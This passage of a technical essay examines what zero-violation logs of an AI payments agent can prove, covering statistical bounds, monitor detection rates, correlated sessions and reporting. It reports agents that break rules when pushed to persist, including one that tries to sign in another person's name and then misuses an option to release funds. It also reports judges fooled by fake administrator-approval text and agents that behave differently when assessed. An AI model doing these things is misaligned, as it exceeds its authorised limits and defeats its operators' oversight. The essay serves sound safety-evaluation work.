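If the true violation rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no violations falls below 5% after about 3,000 tests and below 1% after about 4,600. The payments agent would need seven and a half months to make 3,000 transfers.

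A clean September is 37 times as likely if the agent's violation rate is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so it counts heavily against the higher rate. But it is only 1.4 times as likely at 0.01% as at 0.1%, so it hardly helps to choose between those two. Kaur finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. In 520 tests meant to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence as exactly one harmful output. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, exactly one harmful output provides 1.7 times as much evidence as a clean result.

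How much evidence an operator needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose the payments company initially considers violation rates of 0.5% and 1% equally plausible, and thinks that running the worse agent would cost 100 times as much as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's calculation, it needs 915 clean transfers, or a little over two months' worth, to choose 0.5% over 1%. To choose 0.05% over 0.1%, it needs 9,204, or almost two years' worth.

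### Adding what the operator already believed

The company needs a prior to calculate the probability that the agent's rate lies below some value. The prior describes how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the log. Statisticians often use the beta distribution for this. Its density at rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), and Winkler and colleagues interpret the prior Beta(a, b) as equivalent to having already seen a events in a + b trials. After n clean runs, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n).

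The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean runs, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/(n + 1), which is almost the same as the rule of three.

Besides the uniform prior, another common way to express ignorance is Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. With priors of the form Beta(a, a), where a is at most 1, the 95% limit after ten clean runs ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on a. Winkler and colleagues therefore doubt that any of these priors is neutral when the count is zero. They also point out that these priors assign a 50% chance to rates above 50%, which few people would believe about a medical drug or, probably, a payments agent.

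Winkler and colleagues' main example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent for radiology that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. But the old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and a doctor might expect the new one to be similar. Winkler and colleagues used a prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the 95% upper bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three.

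The same calculation for 400 clean transfers gives:

| Prior | Chance that the next transfer is a violation | 95% limit on the rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.25% | 0.74% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.12% | 0.48% |
| As if one violation in 1,000 earlier transfers, Beta(1, 999) | 0.07% | 0.21% |
| As if two violations in 100 earlier transfers, Beta(2, 98) | 0.40% | 0.95% |

Every row uses the same log. The third prior could be reasonable if the company has long experience with a very similar agent, but it contributes more than twice as much to the answer as the September data does. Someone who chooses the prior after seeing the clean log can make the limit about as low as they like.

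A high estimate of a rate is also not always the cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper bound from the rule of three as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using the lower average rate under a prior based on expert advice gave 5.3%. An operator who uses the upper bound for a monitor that has never raised a false alarm could likewise dismiss its first flag too readily.

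### Systems that must almost never fail

Engineers knew that a clean record has limits as evidence long before language models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

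Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. No feasible test could demonstrate a failure rate that low. A single copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. By the rule of three, the test would have to run three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low.

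Fixing faults does not solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system whose developers made repairs after each failure. After 40 failures, total test time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure; after 130, it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and apparently only a long period without failures can show that it did not. An operator who changes the payments agent's prompt after a violation should therefore be wary of adding the clean transfers from before the change to those after it.

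A strong prior cannot close so large a gap. With a prior of the form Beta(1, b), a limit of one in a billion requires b + n to be about 3 billion. If n is 10,000, nearly all of the assurance comes from b, which represents opinion. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain important in such cases, and want experts to state formally how confident they are in a claim.

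A limit is easier to support for the payments agent. At 400 transfers a month, supporting a limit of 1 violation in 1,000 transfers takes months, though 1 in 100,000 would take 62 years. Tests can run faster than real operation. If a simulated transfer takes a minute, 100 copies of the agent could make 300,000 of them in about two days. But, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, the test cases have to be statistically representative of real use. Otherwise, a clean result on 300,000 invented invoices limits the violation rate only for invoices like those.

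### Allowing for missed violations

So far, a clean run has meant one without a violation, but the company knows only that it has no recorded violations. If a violation has an 80% chance of reaching the log, and the monitor flags 70% of logged violations, the detection probability d is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the company would miss 44% of violations.

If a session has probability p of containing a violation, it has probability d × p of producing a flag. The chance of no flags in n sessions is (1 − dp)^n. Setting this to 5% gives:

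p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d, or about 3/(n × d)

If 600 sessions have no recorded violations and detection is perfect, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.5%. With a detection probability of 0.56, the bound is 0.9%, because the 600 sessions provide only as much evidence as 336 sessions with perfect detection. With a detection probability of 0.1, the bound would be 5%.

The 70% must refer to violations that reached the log. If someone measured it over all violations, it already includes the recording losses, and multiplying by 0.8 would count those losses twice.

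An average detection probability can also hide a kind of violation that the monitor never catches. For example, d is zero for payments that bypass the harness, so no number of clean sessions can put an upper bound on their rate.

Transfers with the verdict "undecidable" should not count as clean. If R1 is undecidable for 100 of the 400 transfers, the other 300 give a bound of 1% instead of 0.75%. Even the 1% bound assumes that the undecidable transfers are no more likely than the rest to be violations, which is doubtful if they are undecidable because approvals are missing.

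### Planting known violations

The company can estimate the detection probability by creating violations and counting how many of them the monitor flags:

1. It sets up a test copy of the agent's system, connected to a dummy bank.
2. It makes transfers that break the rules, by every route the real agent could use, and keeps a separate list of them.
3. The harness writes its log as usual, and the monitor checks it among ordinary records.
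4. The company compares the flags with the list.

Adding false records directly to a stored log is simpler, but it tests only the monitor. In the example, it would give an estimate of about 70% instead of 56%, because it skips the step where some violations fail to reach the log.

Suppose the company plants 50 violations and the monitor flags 28. The estimated detection rate is 56%, but with so few cases the 95% lower limit is only 43%. Using 43% instead of 56% in the formula raises the bound for 600 clean sessions from 0.9% to about 1.15%. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they give at least 90% confidence. To get 95% overall, the company can calculate each limit at 97.5%. Even if the monitor had flagged all 50, it could still miss up to about 6% of such violations, by the rule of three.

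Red-team testers use a similar method, the positive control. They try their attacks on a model that they know can produce the harmful output, and measure how often the attacks succeed. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate, and that without it nobody can judge how much it means when attacks on another model find nothing.

Planted violations may be easier to find than real ones because the people who plant them tend to think of the same cases as the people who wrote the rules. They will probably plant transfers with no approval, whereas a real violation might involve an ambiguous email that the monitor accepts. Kaur raises a related problem with positive controls. If a model behaves differently when it infers that someone is testing it, the control's success rate overstates how well the test would work on the real target.

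In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested language models as judges of 35 harmful instructions, then added a short text to each one suggesting that an administrator had already approved it. With the added text, 8 of 11 judges missed clearly more of the instructions at a fixed threshold, by 20 to 60 percentage points. A company that planted only plain violations would have measured the detection rate without this text, which an attacker would have good reason to include.

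If the monitor catches 80% of planted violations but only 40% of real ones, the bound for 600 clean sessions should be 1.2%, not 0.6%. The company can look for such a difference by recording every real violation it discovers another way, such as through the bank statement or a supplier's complaint, and checking whether the monitor flagged it. The company will have few of these cases, but they are the ones it most needs to catch.

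### From a rate to the coming month

A rate of 0.75% sounds low, but the company will make hundreds of transfers. Butler and Finelli convert a constant failure probability per input into a risk over m future inputs with the formula 1 − (1 − p)^m. If p is the upper bound from n clean runs, this becomes 1 − 0.05^(m/n). After September's 400 clean transfers, the upper bound on the chance of at least one violation is:

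| Future transfers | Upper bound |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75% |
| 40 | 26% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 400 | 95% |

One clean month therefore cannot rule out a 95% chance of a violation in the next. This holds for any number of transfers, because n clean runs always leave an upper bound of 95% on the chance of a violation in the next n. To bring the bound for the coming month down to 5%, the company would need a little over 58 clean months, or almost five years.

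Missed violations raise these figures too. After 600 clean sessions, the bound for the next 30 sessions is 14% if every violation is detected and 23% if each violation has a 0.56 probability of being detected.

The 95% figure is a worst case. To make a forecast, the company has to average over all the rates that its prior and the log leave plausible. With the uniform prior, the chance that the next m transfers are all clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For another 400 transfers this is 401/801, so the chance of at least one violation is just under 50%. With the prior equivalent to one violation in 1,000 earlier transfers, that chance is 22%.

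Putting the average rate from the uniform prior, 0.25%, into Butler and Finelli's formula instead gives 63%, which is too high. The unknown rate is the same for all 400 transfers, so an agent with a low rate is likely to have no violations in October, and one with a high rate is likely to have several. Winkler and colleagues use the beta-binomial distribution for such forecasts because it accounts for this.

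### Violations that take several steps

Some violations take several stages. To pay a fraudster, for example, the payments agent might have to accept a false invoice, change an account number in the supplier register, obtain an approval and send the money. Complete cases would be rare, so testers can start the agent at each stage and see whether it completes that stage.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what can be concluded when an agent is tested on each stage of a task separately and never gets through any of them. Its example is a published evaluation with four stages and ten failed runs at each. If the agent has the same chance p of getting through each stage, the chance of 40 failures is (1 − p)^40, so p is at most 8.8% at 97.5% confidence. The chance of getting through all four stages in a row is then at most 0.088^4, or about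 1 in 16,600. Forty failed runs of the complete task would have limited that chance only to 8.8%, so testing the stages separately can provide far more assurance for the same number of runs.

The number of future attempts this covers depends on what the agent loses when it fails. An attempt is one try at one stage. The aim is to keep the chance of completing the task at or below 1%.

If every failure sends the agent back to the first stage, the forty failed runs cover 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, they cover only ten, because it then needs four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. With an 8.8% chance of success on each attempt, the probability of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven.

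The difference grows with the number of attempts. To limit the chance of completion to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 failed runs if each failure erases all progress, and about 16 million if none does.

This matters for an agent with a memory. If the payments agent loses its context at midnight but keeps its notes and the supplier register, a changed account number is still there in the morning. The paper's figures don't apply directly, because its resets happen after failures rather than at a set time. But the more an agent carries over, the less we can infer about the whole task from its failures at separate stages.

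The calculation also assumes that the agent is never more likely to get through a stage in real use than in the tests, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption, and the tests do not check it. It fails if the agent learns from its failed attempts, or if something hidden affects every stage. Suppose 1% of sessions contain a malicious email that gets the agent through both stages of a two-stage violation. Tests would show a 1% chance at each stage, and multiplying these gives 0.01% for both, but the true figure is 1%.

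### From a single step to a whole session

A monitor's miss rate usually refers to one action, but the operator wants to know the chance that the monitor misses a violation during a session. Ray links the two for a gate that judges each action before it happens. Let H be the number of actions in a session and δ the risk the operator accepts per session. If the gate's chance of letting a violation through is at most δ/H at each action, then the chance of at least one getting through in the session is at most δ. This follows because the probability of at least one of several events never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, which here is at most H × δ/H = δ. The actions do not have to be independent.

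For a session of 20 actions and an accepted risk of 1%, the gate may miss at most 0.05% of violations. This limit is strict because it allows for every action being a violation. If violations are rare and the actions are independent, a much weaker gate may be enough. The risk per session is then 1 − (1 − qβ)^H, where H is the number of actions in the session, q is the share of actions that are violations, and β is the miss rate. If 1% of actions are violations and the gate misses 30% of them, the risk over 20 actions is 5.8%. An operator needs to know q to rely on this formula, but the clean log leaves q uncertain.

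Ray uses conformal risk control to adjust the gate's threshold on a set of known violations and reach a target miss rate. The method adds one miss to the number observed in the set, so with n known violations it cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). A guarantee of 0.05% would take 1,999 known violations, and most operators could get that many only by planting them. Ray also shows that calibrating on whole sessions avoids dividing the risk by H. In principle, 99 sessions would then be enough to guarantee a miss rate of 1% per session.

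The guarantee is an average over sessions and over possible calibration sets, and the gate may have to block almost everything to meet it. Ray calibrated 23 judges on halves of the set of 35 harmful instructions. To meet a target miss rate of 5%, every judge had to block every action, probably because 17 or 18 examples are too few to guarantee a rate below about 5.3%. With a target of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the harmful instructions but blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

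The calibration examples must also be statistically interchangeable with the violations the gate will face, a difficulty that planted violations share. If an attacker can disguise violations so that the miss rate rises by η, the bound for a session of H actions rises by up to H × η. In a session of 20 actions, a one-percentage-point increase in the miss rate can raise the bound from 1% to 21%.

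## When past clean runs do not predict the next one

The limits given so far on the violation rate assume that runs are independent and that each has the same chance of containing a violation. Neither assumption is quite true of the payments agent, because it keeps notes, receives updates and works with a bookkeeper who can say no. Without them, a clean log usually supports a weaker claim about future runs, and sometimes none.

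### Many actions in few sessions

Suppose a busier agent takes 1,000 actions in each of 30 sessions, and a complete check finds no violations. If the 30,000 actions were independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would be 3/30,000, or 0.01%. But actions in the same session share a prompt, notes and whatever the agent has read that day, so an agent that misreads a rule at 09:00 will probably misread it again at 10:00.

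Statisticians who survey whole households have the same problem, and they correct for it with the design effect:

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ

Here b is the number of observations in each group, and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same group. *Assessing the burden of dengue among household members in Alaminos, Laguna*, a study in the Philippines, assumed three people per household and a correlation of 0.4, which gives D = 1.8. For the agent, b is 1,000, so even a correlation of 0.1 gives D = 1 + 999 × 0.1 = 100.9. The 30,000 actions then carry as much information as about 297 independent ones (30,000/100.9), and the upper bound rises from 0.01% to about 1%.

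The design effect describes the variance of an estimated rate, so using it in the zero-failure formula is an approximation. One simple pattern of violations gives almost the same result. Suppose that most sessions never produce a violation, but in a few bad sessions a tenth of the actions are violations. The correlation within sessions is then about 0.1. A bad session would almost certainly show at least one violation in 1,000 actions, so after 30 clean sessions the upper limit on the share of bad sessions is 9.5%, and the limit on the overall violation rate is a tenth of that, or about 1%. Other patterns with the same correlation can give a lower limit. It is about 0.23% if the violation rate varies smoothly between sessions, following a beta distribution.

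Longer sessions add very little information, but more sessions add a lot:

| Sessions | Actions per session | Equivalent independent actions | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 1,000 | 297 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 10,000 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 100 | 2,752 | 0.11% |

The operator can't estimate ρ from a clean log. This correlation is the variance between sessions divided by the total variance, and both are zero in a log without violations. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, a study of Australian general practice, calculates the correlation from a ratio of two variances, which would also be 0/0 here. The operator has to estimate it from something that varies, such as refused requests, or from tests in which violations occur.

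Published figures help only a little. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 for agents run up to 64 times on each question from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. Those correlations are for whether repeated answers to one question were correct, not whether actions in one session break a rule. Still, they give no reason to think that 0.1 is too high. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 actions would provide as much information as about 60 independent ones, and the bound would be 5%.

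An operator who doesn't know the correlation within sessions can treat each session as one unit. The limit of 9.5% of sessions then holds regardless of that correlation. However, this is a much weaker claim, and it doesn't limit how many violations a bad session contains.

### Sessions that share a workspace

This remedy still requires the sessions to be independent, and starting with an empty context at midnight does not guarantee that. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar handover in a sandbox. One agent worked on a coding task for up to seven steps. A second agent, with an empty context, then continued in the same workspace for up to eight. A violation was an executed command that broke the sandbox's policy, for example by accessing the network or changing files outside the permitted folders.

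In 1,600 such relays, the first agent broke the policy in 16.9% and the second in 11.5%. Both broke it in 8.5%, compared with about 2% expected if their violations were independent. The inherited workspace may not explain all of the difference, because both agents worked on the same task and some tasks lead to more violations than others. The payments agent has the same mailbox and suppliers every day, so violations in its sessions could be correlated for either reason.

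The cautious solution is to treat all sessions that share notes as one unit, but then September counts as a single clean run, which leaves an upper bound of 95%. The company could instead run tests from separate starting points, which need to resemble the states in which real sessions start. When Zhao and colleagues started the second agent in a clean workspace, it broke the policy in 17.8% of runs, compared with 11.5% in the relay. When they started it from saved copies of the first agent's finished workspace, it broke the policy in just under 12%. The payments company would have to save copies of the agent's notes and files on many different days, because tests that all start from one copy share any problems in that copy.

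### Clean because somebody was checking

An agent can have a clean record because a person stopped its mistakes. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) study when an operator can safely stop approving an agent's actions one by one. They describe a gate, sold by their company, that counts clean approvals separately for each kind of action on each resource. After enough in a row, the gate lets the agent perform that kind of action unattended.

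A common rule drops human approval after ten clean approvals, but ten are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to 25.9% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 clean approvals, and lowering it to 2% takes 149. One proposed gate always requires human approval for the 13 most severe classes of action, such as reading credentials or running destructive commands, however long the clean record.

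A higher threshold does not help if the runs are clean because a reviewer caught the agent's errors. Suppose the payments agent proposes 420 transfers in September, and the bookkeeper rejects 20 because the amount is wrong. The 400 transfers that reach the bank are all correct. Their clean record gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the error rate, but the agent got 4.8% of its proposals wrong. If the company stops requiring approvals in October because of September's record, it should expect about 20 wrong payments.

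The company can reduce this error by recording every rejection and its reason, and by dividing by the number of proposals. This takes the bookkeeper some time. The estimate may still be wrong, because the bookkeeper may have missed some mistakes and the agent may make different proposals when nobody reviews them. Taneja and Weber say they know of no way to correct for this from the approval record alone. The company could let the agent work without a reviewer on a copy of the system with a dummy bank, and have the bookkeeper grade all its payments afterwards. This measures how the agent behaves without review, but the bookkeeper has to do the work twice.

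### After a change to the agent

Suppose the company wants to replace its payment gate with a stricter one and has six months of logs from the old one. Zhao and colleagues give two conditions under which old logs can support approving such a change:

- Nothing else changes. The model, the tools, the users and the computing environment must all behave as they did when the harness wrote the log. A provider that updates a model without changing its name breaks this condition.
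- The agent does not anticipate the change. It must behave as before until the new gate first acts, so the operator cannot announce the gate in the prompt.

If both hold, the operator can replay each logged run through the new gate until the gate would first have acted differently. If that never happens, the run would have gone the same way, so its logged outcome still applies. If the new gate would have ended the run, the operator can still tell from the log whether there would have been a violation, provided the log shows which violations came before the stop. For one gate of this kind, 300 logged runs supported an upper bound of 6.4% on the share of runs with a violation when the timing of each violation was known, and only 15.9% when it wasn't.

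A gate that refuses a call and lets the agent try again is harder to judge, because the old log contains no refusals and therefore no evidence of how the agent reacts to one. Zhao and colleagues examined two such gates using a log of 7,200 sandbox runs without a gate. They had decided in advance to approve a gate only if the data supported a violation rate of at most 25% and a task success rate of at least 37%.

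| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in which the gate would have refused a call | 14% | 41% |
| Violation rate, from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Violation rate, after rerunning those runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Violation rate, in live tests | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers could not decide either case from the log alone. They calculated the lower figure for each gate by assuming that the agent gives up after a refusal, and the upper one by assuming that it breaks the policy whenever it has a step left. To find out which was closer, they reran only the runs with a refusal, starting each from a copy of the sandbox saved just before the refused call. They then approved gate 2 and rejected gate 1, and the live tests led to the same decisions.

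The reruns needed 15% as many model calls as the live tests of both gates. But they were possible only because the harness had saved the sandbox before every call that looked risky. Each save took about three seconds, and the saved copies averaged 61 megabytes per run. An operator who starts saving copies only after deciding on a change can't rerun the old runs this way. The payments agent is also harder to replay than a coding agent with separate tasks. If the new gate refuses a transfer on 3 September, the agent's notes from that day may differ, and so may everything it does for the rest of the month.

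Past clean runs may not predict the next one if the model is replaced or the agent is told about a safety gate. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model, the new one reproduced none of 99 logged runs, whereas the old one reproduced all 99, so replay could not be used to check the new model. In another test, they told the agent about a gate that ends a run at the first risky call. The gate ended 181 of 400 runs, compared with 153 when the agent did not know about it. Ten runs in each case contained a violation, so the change in behaviour did not make the agent measurably safer or more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues note that other effects of the longer prompt could also explain the change.

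When the model changes, the simplest remedy is to reset the count to zero, using the restart records to find where each version began. This leaves the company with a shorter record. If it updates the model every month, it never has more than about 400 comparable transfers, so the bound never falls below 0.75%. With weekly updates, the bound stays above 3%. The company could instead use the old record as a prior, but the result would then depend on its opinion that the two versions are alike.

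### The same agent under harder conditions

An unchanged agent may behave worse when its work gets harder. If the bookkeeper answered every request within an hour in September, the agent could follow R1 and still pay every invoice on time. The September log would then be little evidence of whether the agent would follow R1 in a week when the bookkeeper is away.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that conflict with a rule. Its 97 scenarios are set in seven invented organisations, with internal documents, chat and work tools. A user assigns an ordinary job and leaves. The agent can complete the job only by breaking a rule that the user has no authority to lift, so an agent that follows the rule has to stop short and report back. In one scenario, a payment needs two signatures and has only one.

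Each scenario has one version where the rule is in an internal document and another where the user states it. The researchers ran both versions with and without what they call persistence. With persistence, the prompt tells the agent to see the job through to completion, and if the agent stops early, the harness sends it back to work with a reminder, up to six times. The reminders state that they do not come from the user. Ordinary code checked the tool logs and the final state of the system to determine whether the agent had broken the rule. The full test covered 12 models with public weights and 13,968 runs, including control runs in which no rule blocked the task.

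| Where the rule is | Violations without persistence | Violations with persistence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The results behind these averages vary widely. When the harness pushed the agent to persist and the rule was in a document, GLM 5.3 broke the rule in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. When the user stated the rule and the harness did not push, gpt-oss-120b broke it in only 12.9%. A clean or nearly clean record under the milder conditions would have been a very poor predictor of behavior under the harsher ones.

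The agents had usually seen the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the document-rule violations with persistence, the text of the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. In one run, Gemma 4 12B had to release a research grant that lacked a signature. It tried to sign in the name of an authorised person, and when the tool rejected this, the model stopped and reported that the payment was waiting. After the second reminder, it noted that one option was meant for payments that a bank had returned, then used that option to release the money. When the user stated the same rule, the model did not release the money, even after six reminders.

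Half of the runs that broke a rule only with persistence did so before any reminder arrived, so the opening instruction to finish the job was enough to cause those violations without the reminders. Persistence also raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. Because the share of runs with a violation rose by only about a third, an operator who counted violations per call could have concluded that the agents had improved.

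None of these rates applies directly to the payments agent. In every scenario with a rule, Lee and colleagues made the rule block the goal, which happens in only a small part of ordinary work. They used a single harness and did not test proprietary models or models trained to persist. Still, persistence raised the violation rate fairly consistently, in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule location, and 14 of these increases were statistically significant.

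The remedy is to count the difficult cases separately. Suppose that in September only 12 of the 400 invoices still lacked an approval on the day they were due, and the agent waited every time. The upper bound on its violation rate is 22% for these cases, compared with 0.75% for all 400 invoices. If its true violation rate in these cases is 5%, it had a 54% chance of getting through September without a violation. With 120 such invoices in October, while the bookkeeper is on holiday, it would have a 99.8% chance of at least one. Separate counts leave few cases in each group, so the bounds are wide. The company can get more cases by testing a copy of the agent on overdue invoices with no bookkeeper to ask, but this requires extra test runs and again depends on how realistic the tests are.

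### Choosing when to stop counting

A bad agent can look safe if someone chooses when to start or stop the count depending on the results. Suppose the agent breaks a rule in 1% of its transfers. The chance that 299 transfers chosen in advance are all clean is just under 5%, which is why 299 clean transfers would support a claim of "below 1%, with 95% confidence". But suppose the company restarts the count after every violation and makes the claim as soon as it has 299 clean transfers in a row. It will eventually get there, after about 1,900 transfers on average, or less than five months, and the claim will be false because the agent's violation rate is still 1%. Ending the count early because a payment looks suspicious has a similar effect.

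The threshold that Taneja and Weber propose has this weakness, because a rejection sets the count back to zero and the agent can then try again. For a failure rate ε and a threshold of N clean approvals in a row, the expected number of approvals before the agent passes is

(1 − (1 − ε)^N) / (ε(1 − ε)^N)

An agent that fails on ε = 5% of runs needs an average of 392 runs to reach N = 59 clean runs in a row. Taneja and Weber present this figure as a measure of the reviewer time required. It also means that such an agent will eventually qualify to work unattended, so the 95% confidence applies to one attempt and not to the procedure as a whole.

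The company can solve the problem by fixing the count in advance. It can announce that it will judge the claim on the next 299 transfers, and then count all of them. It has to wait for the result, and it cannot make the claim if any of those transfers contains a violation.

A more flexible rule lets the company stop at any time. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, uses one based on a likelihood ratio. Before counting, the company chooses a rate that it hopes for, say 0.1%, and a rate that it wants to exclude, say 1%. It then keeps a score that starts at 1:

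- Each clean transfer multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, because a clean transfer is that much more likely at the lower rate.
- Each violation divides the score by 10, because a violation is ten times as likely at the higher rate.
- If the score reaches 20, the company may claim that the rate is below 1%.

If the chance of a violation is at least 1% at every transfer, the score does not grow on average. It then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the company checks. To allow for this repeated checking, the company needs 332 clean transfers instead of 299, or 587 in total if one is a violation. The transfers don't have to be independent, but the guarantee does not cover an agent whose risk drops below 1% for long stretches and is very high in between, as in the example of a few bad sessions.

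An operator can choose a convenient definition of a violation, just as they can choose a convenient stopping date. Zhao and colleagues warn that an operator could pick a measure of harm or a margin that favours approval, and recommend declaring both, along with the decision rule, before reading any results. An operator who does this and later finds that the measure was badly chosen has to start again, or at least report both versions.

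### Behaviour that depends on the assessment

If an agent behaves differently when someone is assessing it, a violation rate certified from assessed runs does not limit how often it commits violations at other times, however many of the assessed runs were clean. The same is true if an adversary who can influence the agent behaves differently during assessment.

Continuing to check an agent after approval, and being able to withdraw that approval, helps reduce violations. In one of Singh's tests, a monitor that kept running and could permanently revoke permission reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 task opportunities. The agent also completed less work because it got no more tasks after a revocation.

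For the payments agent, the company can log every session in the same way and run the structural rules on all of them. Someone has to read a session to check the content rules, so the company can pick sessions at random after they end, without announcing which ones or when. Reading takes time, and a small sample finds rare problems slowly. If the bookkeeper reads one session in ten and never misses anything, a violation that only a reader would notice has to occur in 29 sessions before there is a 95% chance that the bookkeeper has caught it at least once.

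## How results should be reported

The payments company has checked September's log, and its bank or insurer may ask about the result. The company could truthfully write "We found no violations", but so could one that had checked only R2 or had lost half its log. The reader needs enough detail to tell these cases apart.

### A report for September

The figures in this model report are invented, but they fit the agent's earlier history, including the crash during the payment to Cedar.

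| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Result | No recorded violation of R1, R2 or R3 |
| Rules | Version 3, fixed on 28 August; full text attached |
| One violation | A completed transfer that breaks at least one rule |
| Period | 1 to 30 September 2026 |
| Exposure | 400 transfers in 31 sessions, with 30 restarts: 29 planned, one after a crash |
| Agent | The same model version, prompt and harness throughout; names and hashes attached |
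| Coverage | The log contains all 400 payments on the bank statement; coverage of other actions is unknown |
| Gaps | A disk failure erased the approvals given on 16 September from 13:00 to 15:00 |
| Verdicts on R1 | Violated: 0. No violation so far: 394. Undecidable: 6 |
| Verdicts on R2 and on R3 | Violated: 0. No violation so far: 400. Undecidable: 0 |
| Refusals | The gate blocked 9 requests; the bookkeeper rejected 20 of 420 proposals |
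| Detection | The monitor flagged 50 of 50 violations planted in a test copy |
| Upper bound on the violation rate | 1.0% of transfers, at 95% confidence; assumptions attached |
| Not checked | Content rules; repeat payments of invoices first paid before 2026 |
| Who checked | The company's engineer; an outside accountant repeated the check |
| Who could alter the log | Two engineers; the accountant receives the latest hash every night, and all of them match |
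| Date of the report | 5 October 2026, first version |

The company set the rules before the first transfer, so nobody could tailor them to the log. If it rewords R1 in November and checks September again, it should issue a second version of the report that shows the counts under both the old and new wording.

The six undecidable transfers took place between 13:00 on 16 September and 15:00 the next day. The log has no approval for any of them, but the bookkeeper may have approved them during the two hours whose records are lost. If the monitor made no mistakes, September therefore had between zero and six violations of R1.

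The upper bound uses only the 394 transfers that the monitor could decide under all three rules. The absence of flags in these transfers limits the rate of detectable violations to 0.93%, at 97.5% confidence. The 50 planted violations support a detection probability of at least 92.9%, also at 97.5% confidence. Dividing 0.93% by 0.929 gives an upper bound of 1.0%, with a combined confidence of at least 95%. If the company had ignored the undecidable transfers and assumed perfect detection, it would have reported a bound of 0.75%.

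The attached assumptions should include these:

- Future transfers resemble September's, and the agent's version stays the same.
- A violation in one transfer does not make others more likely.
- Real violations are as easy to catch as the planted ones.
- The gate and the bookkeeper stay in place.

If the second assumption seems doubtful, the company can report results by session. Of the 31 sessions, 29 had no undecidable transfers, so the same calculation gives an upper limit of 13% on the share of sessions with a violation.

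### "Zero violations in 30 restarts"

The company could also describe September as "zero violations in 30 restarts". This is accurate, but it leaves out the rules and the number of transfers, so an agent that did nothing all month would have the same record.

The phrase also makes each restart sound like a test the agent passed. Twenty-nine of the restarts followed planned stops at midnight, after the harness had finished its current action. Only one followed a crash, which is when a double payment is most likely. One clean restart after a crash leaves an upper bound of 95% on the chance of a violation after the next crash, so the company has learned almost nothing about crashes. It could learn more by crashing a test copy a hundred times in the middle of payments.

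The evidence supports a longer statement:

> In September 2026 the agent made 400 transfers and restarted 30 times. The monitor flagged no violation of R1, R2 or R3 in the 394 transfers with complete records. Six transfers lacked the approval records needed to check R1.

Someone deciding whether to keep the agent also needs the upper bound. The report should state it in a separate sentence with its assumptions, because it applies to future transfers and the statement above covers only September's.

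### The Auditability Card

The card that Nian and colleagues propose describes the logging system instead of a month's result. The first five of its six questions cover what an auditor has to establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The sixth is about what happens when logs are missing. They filled in a partial card for Aegis, their own program that checks tool calls before they run. The last column gives possible answers for the payments agent.

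| Question | Aegis | Payments agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls with arguments, output, time and decision | Transfers, refused requests and approvals, but not every email read |
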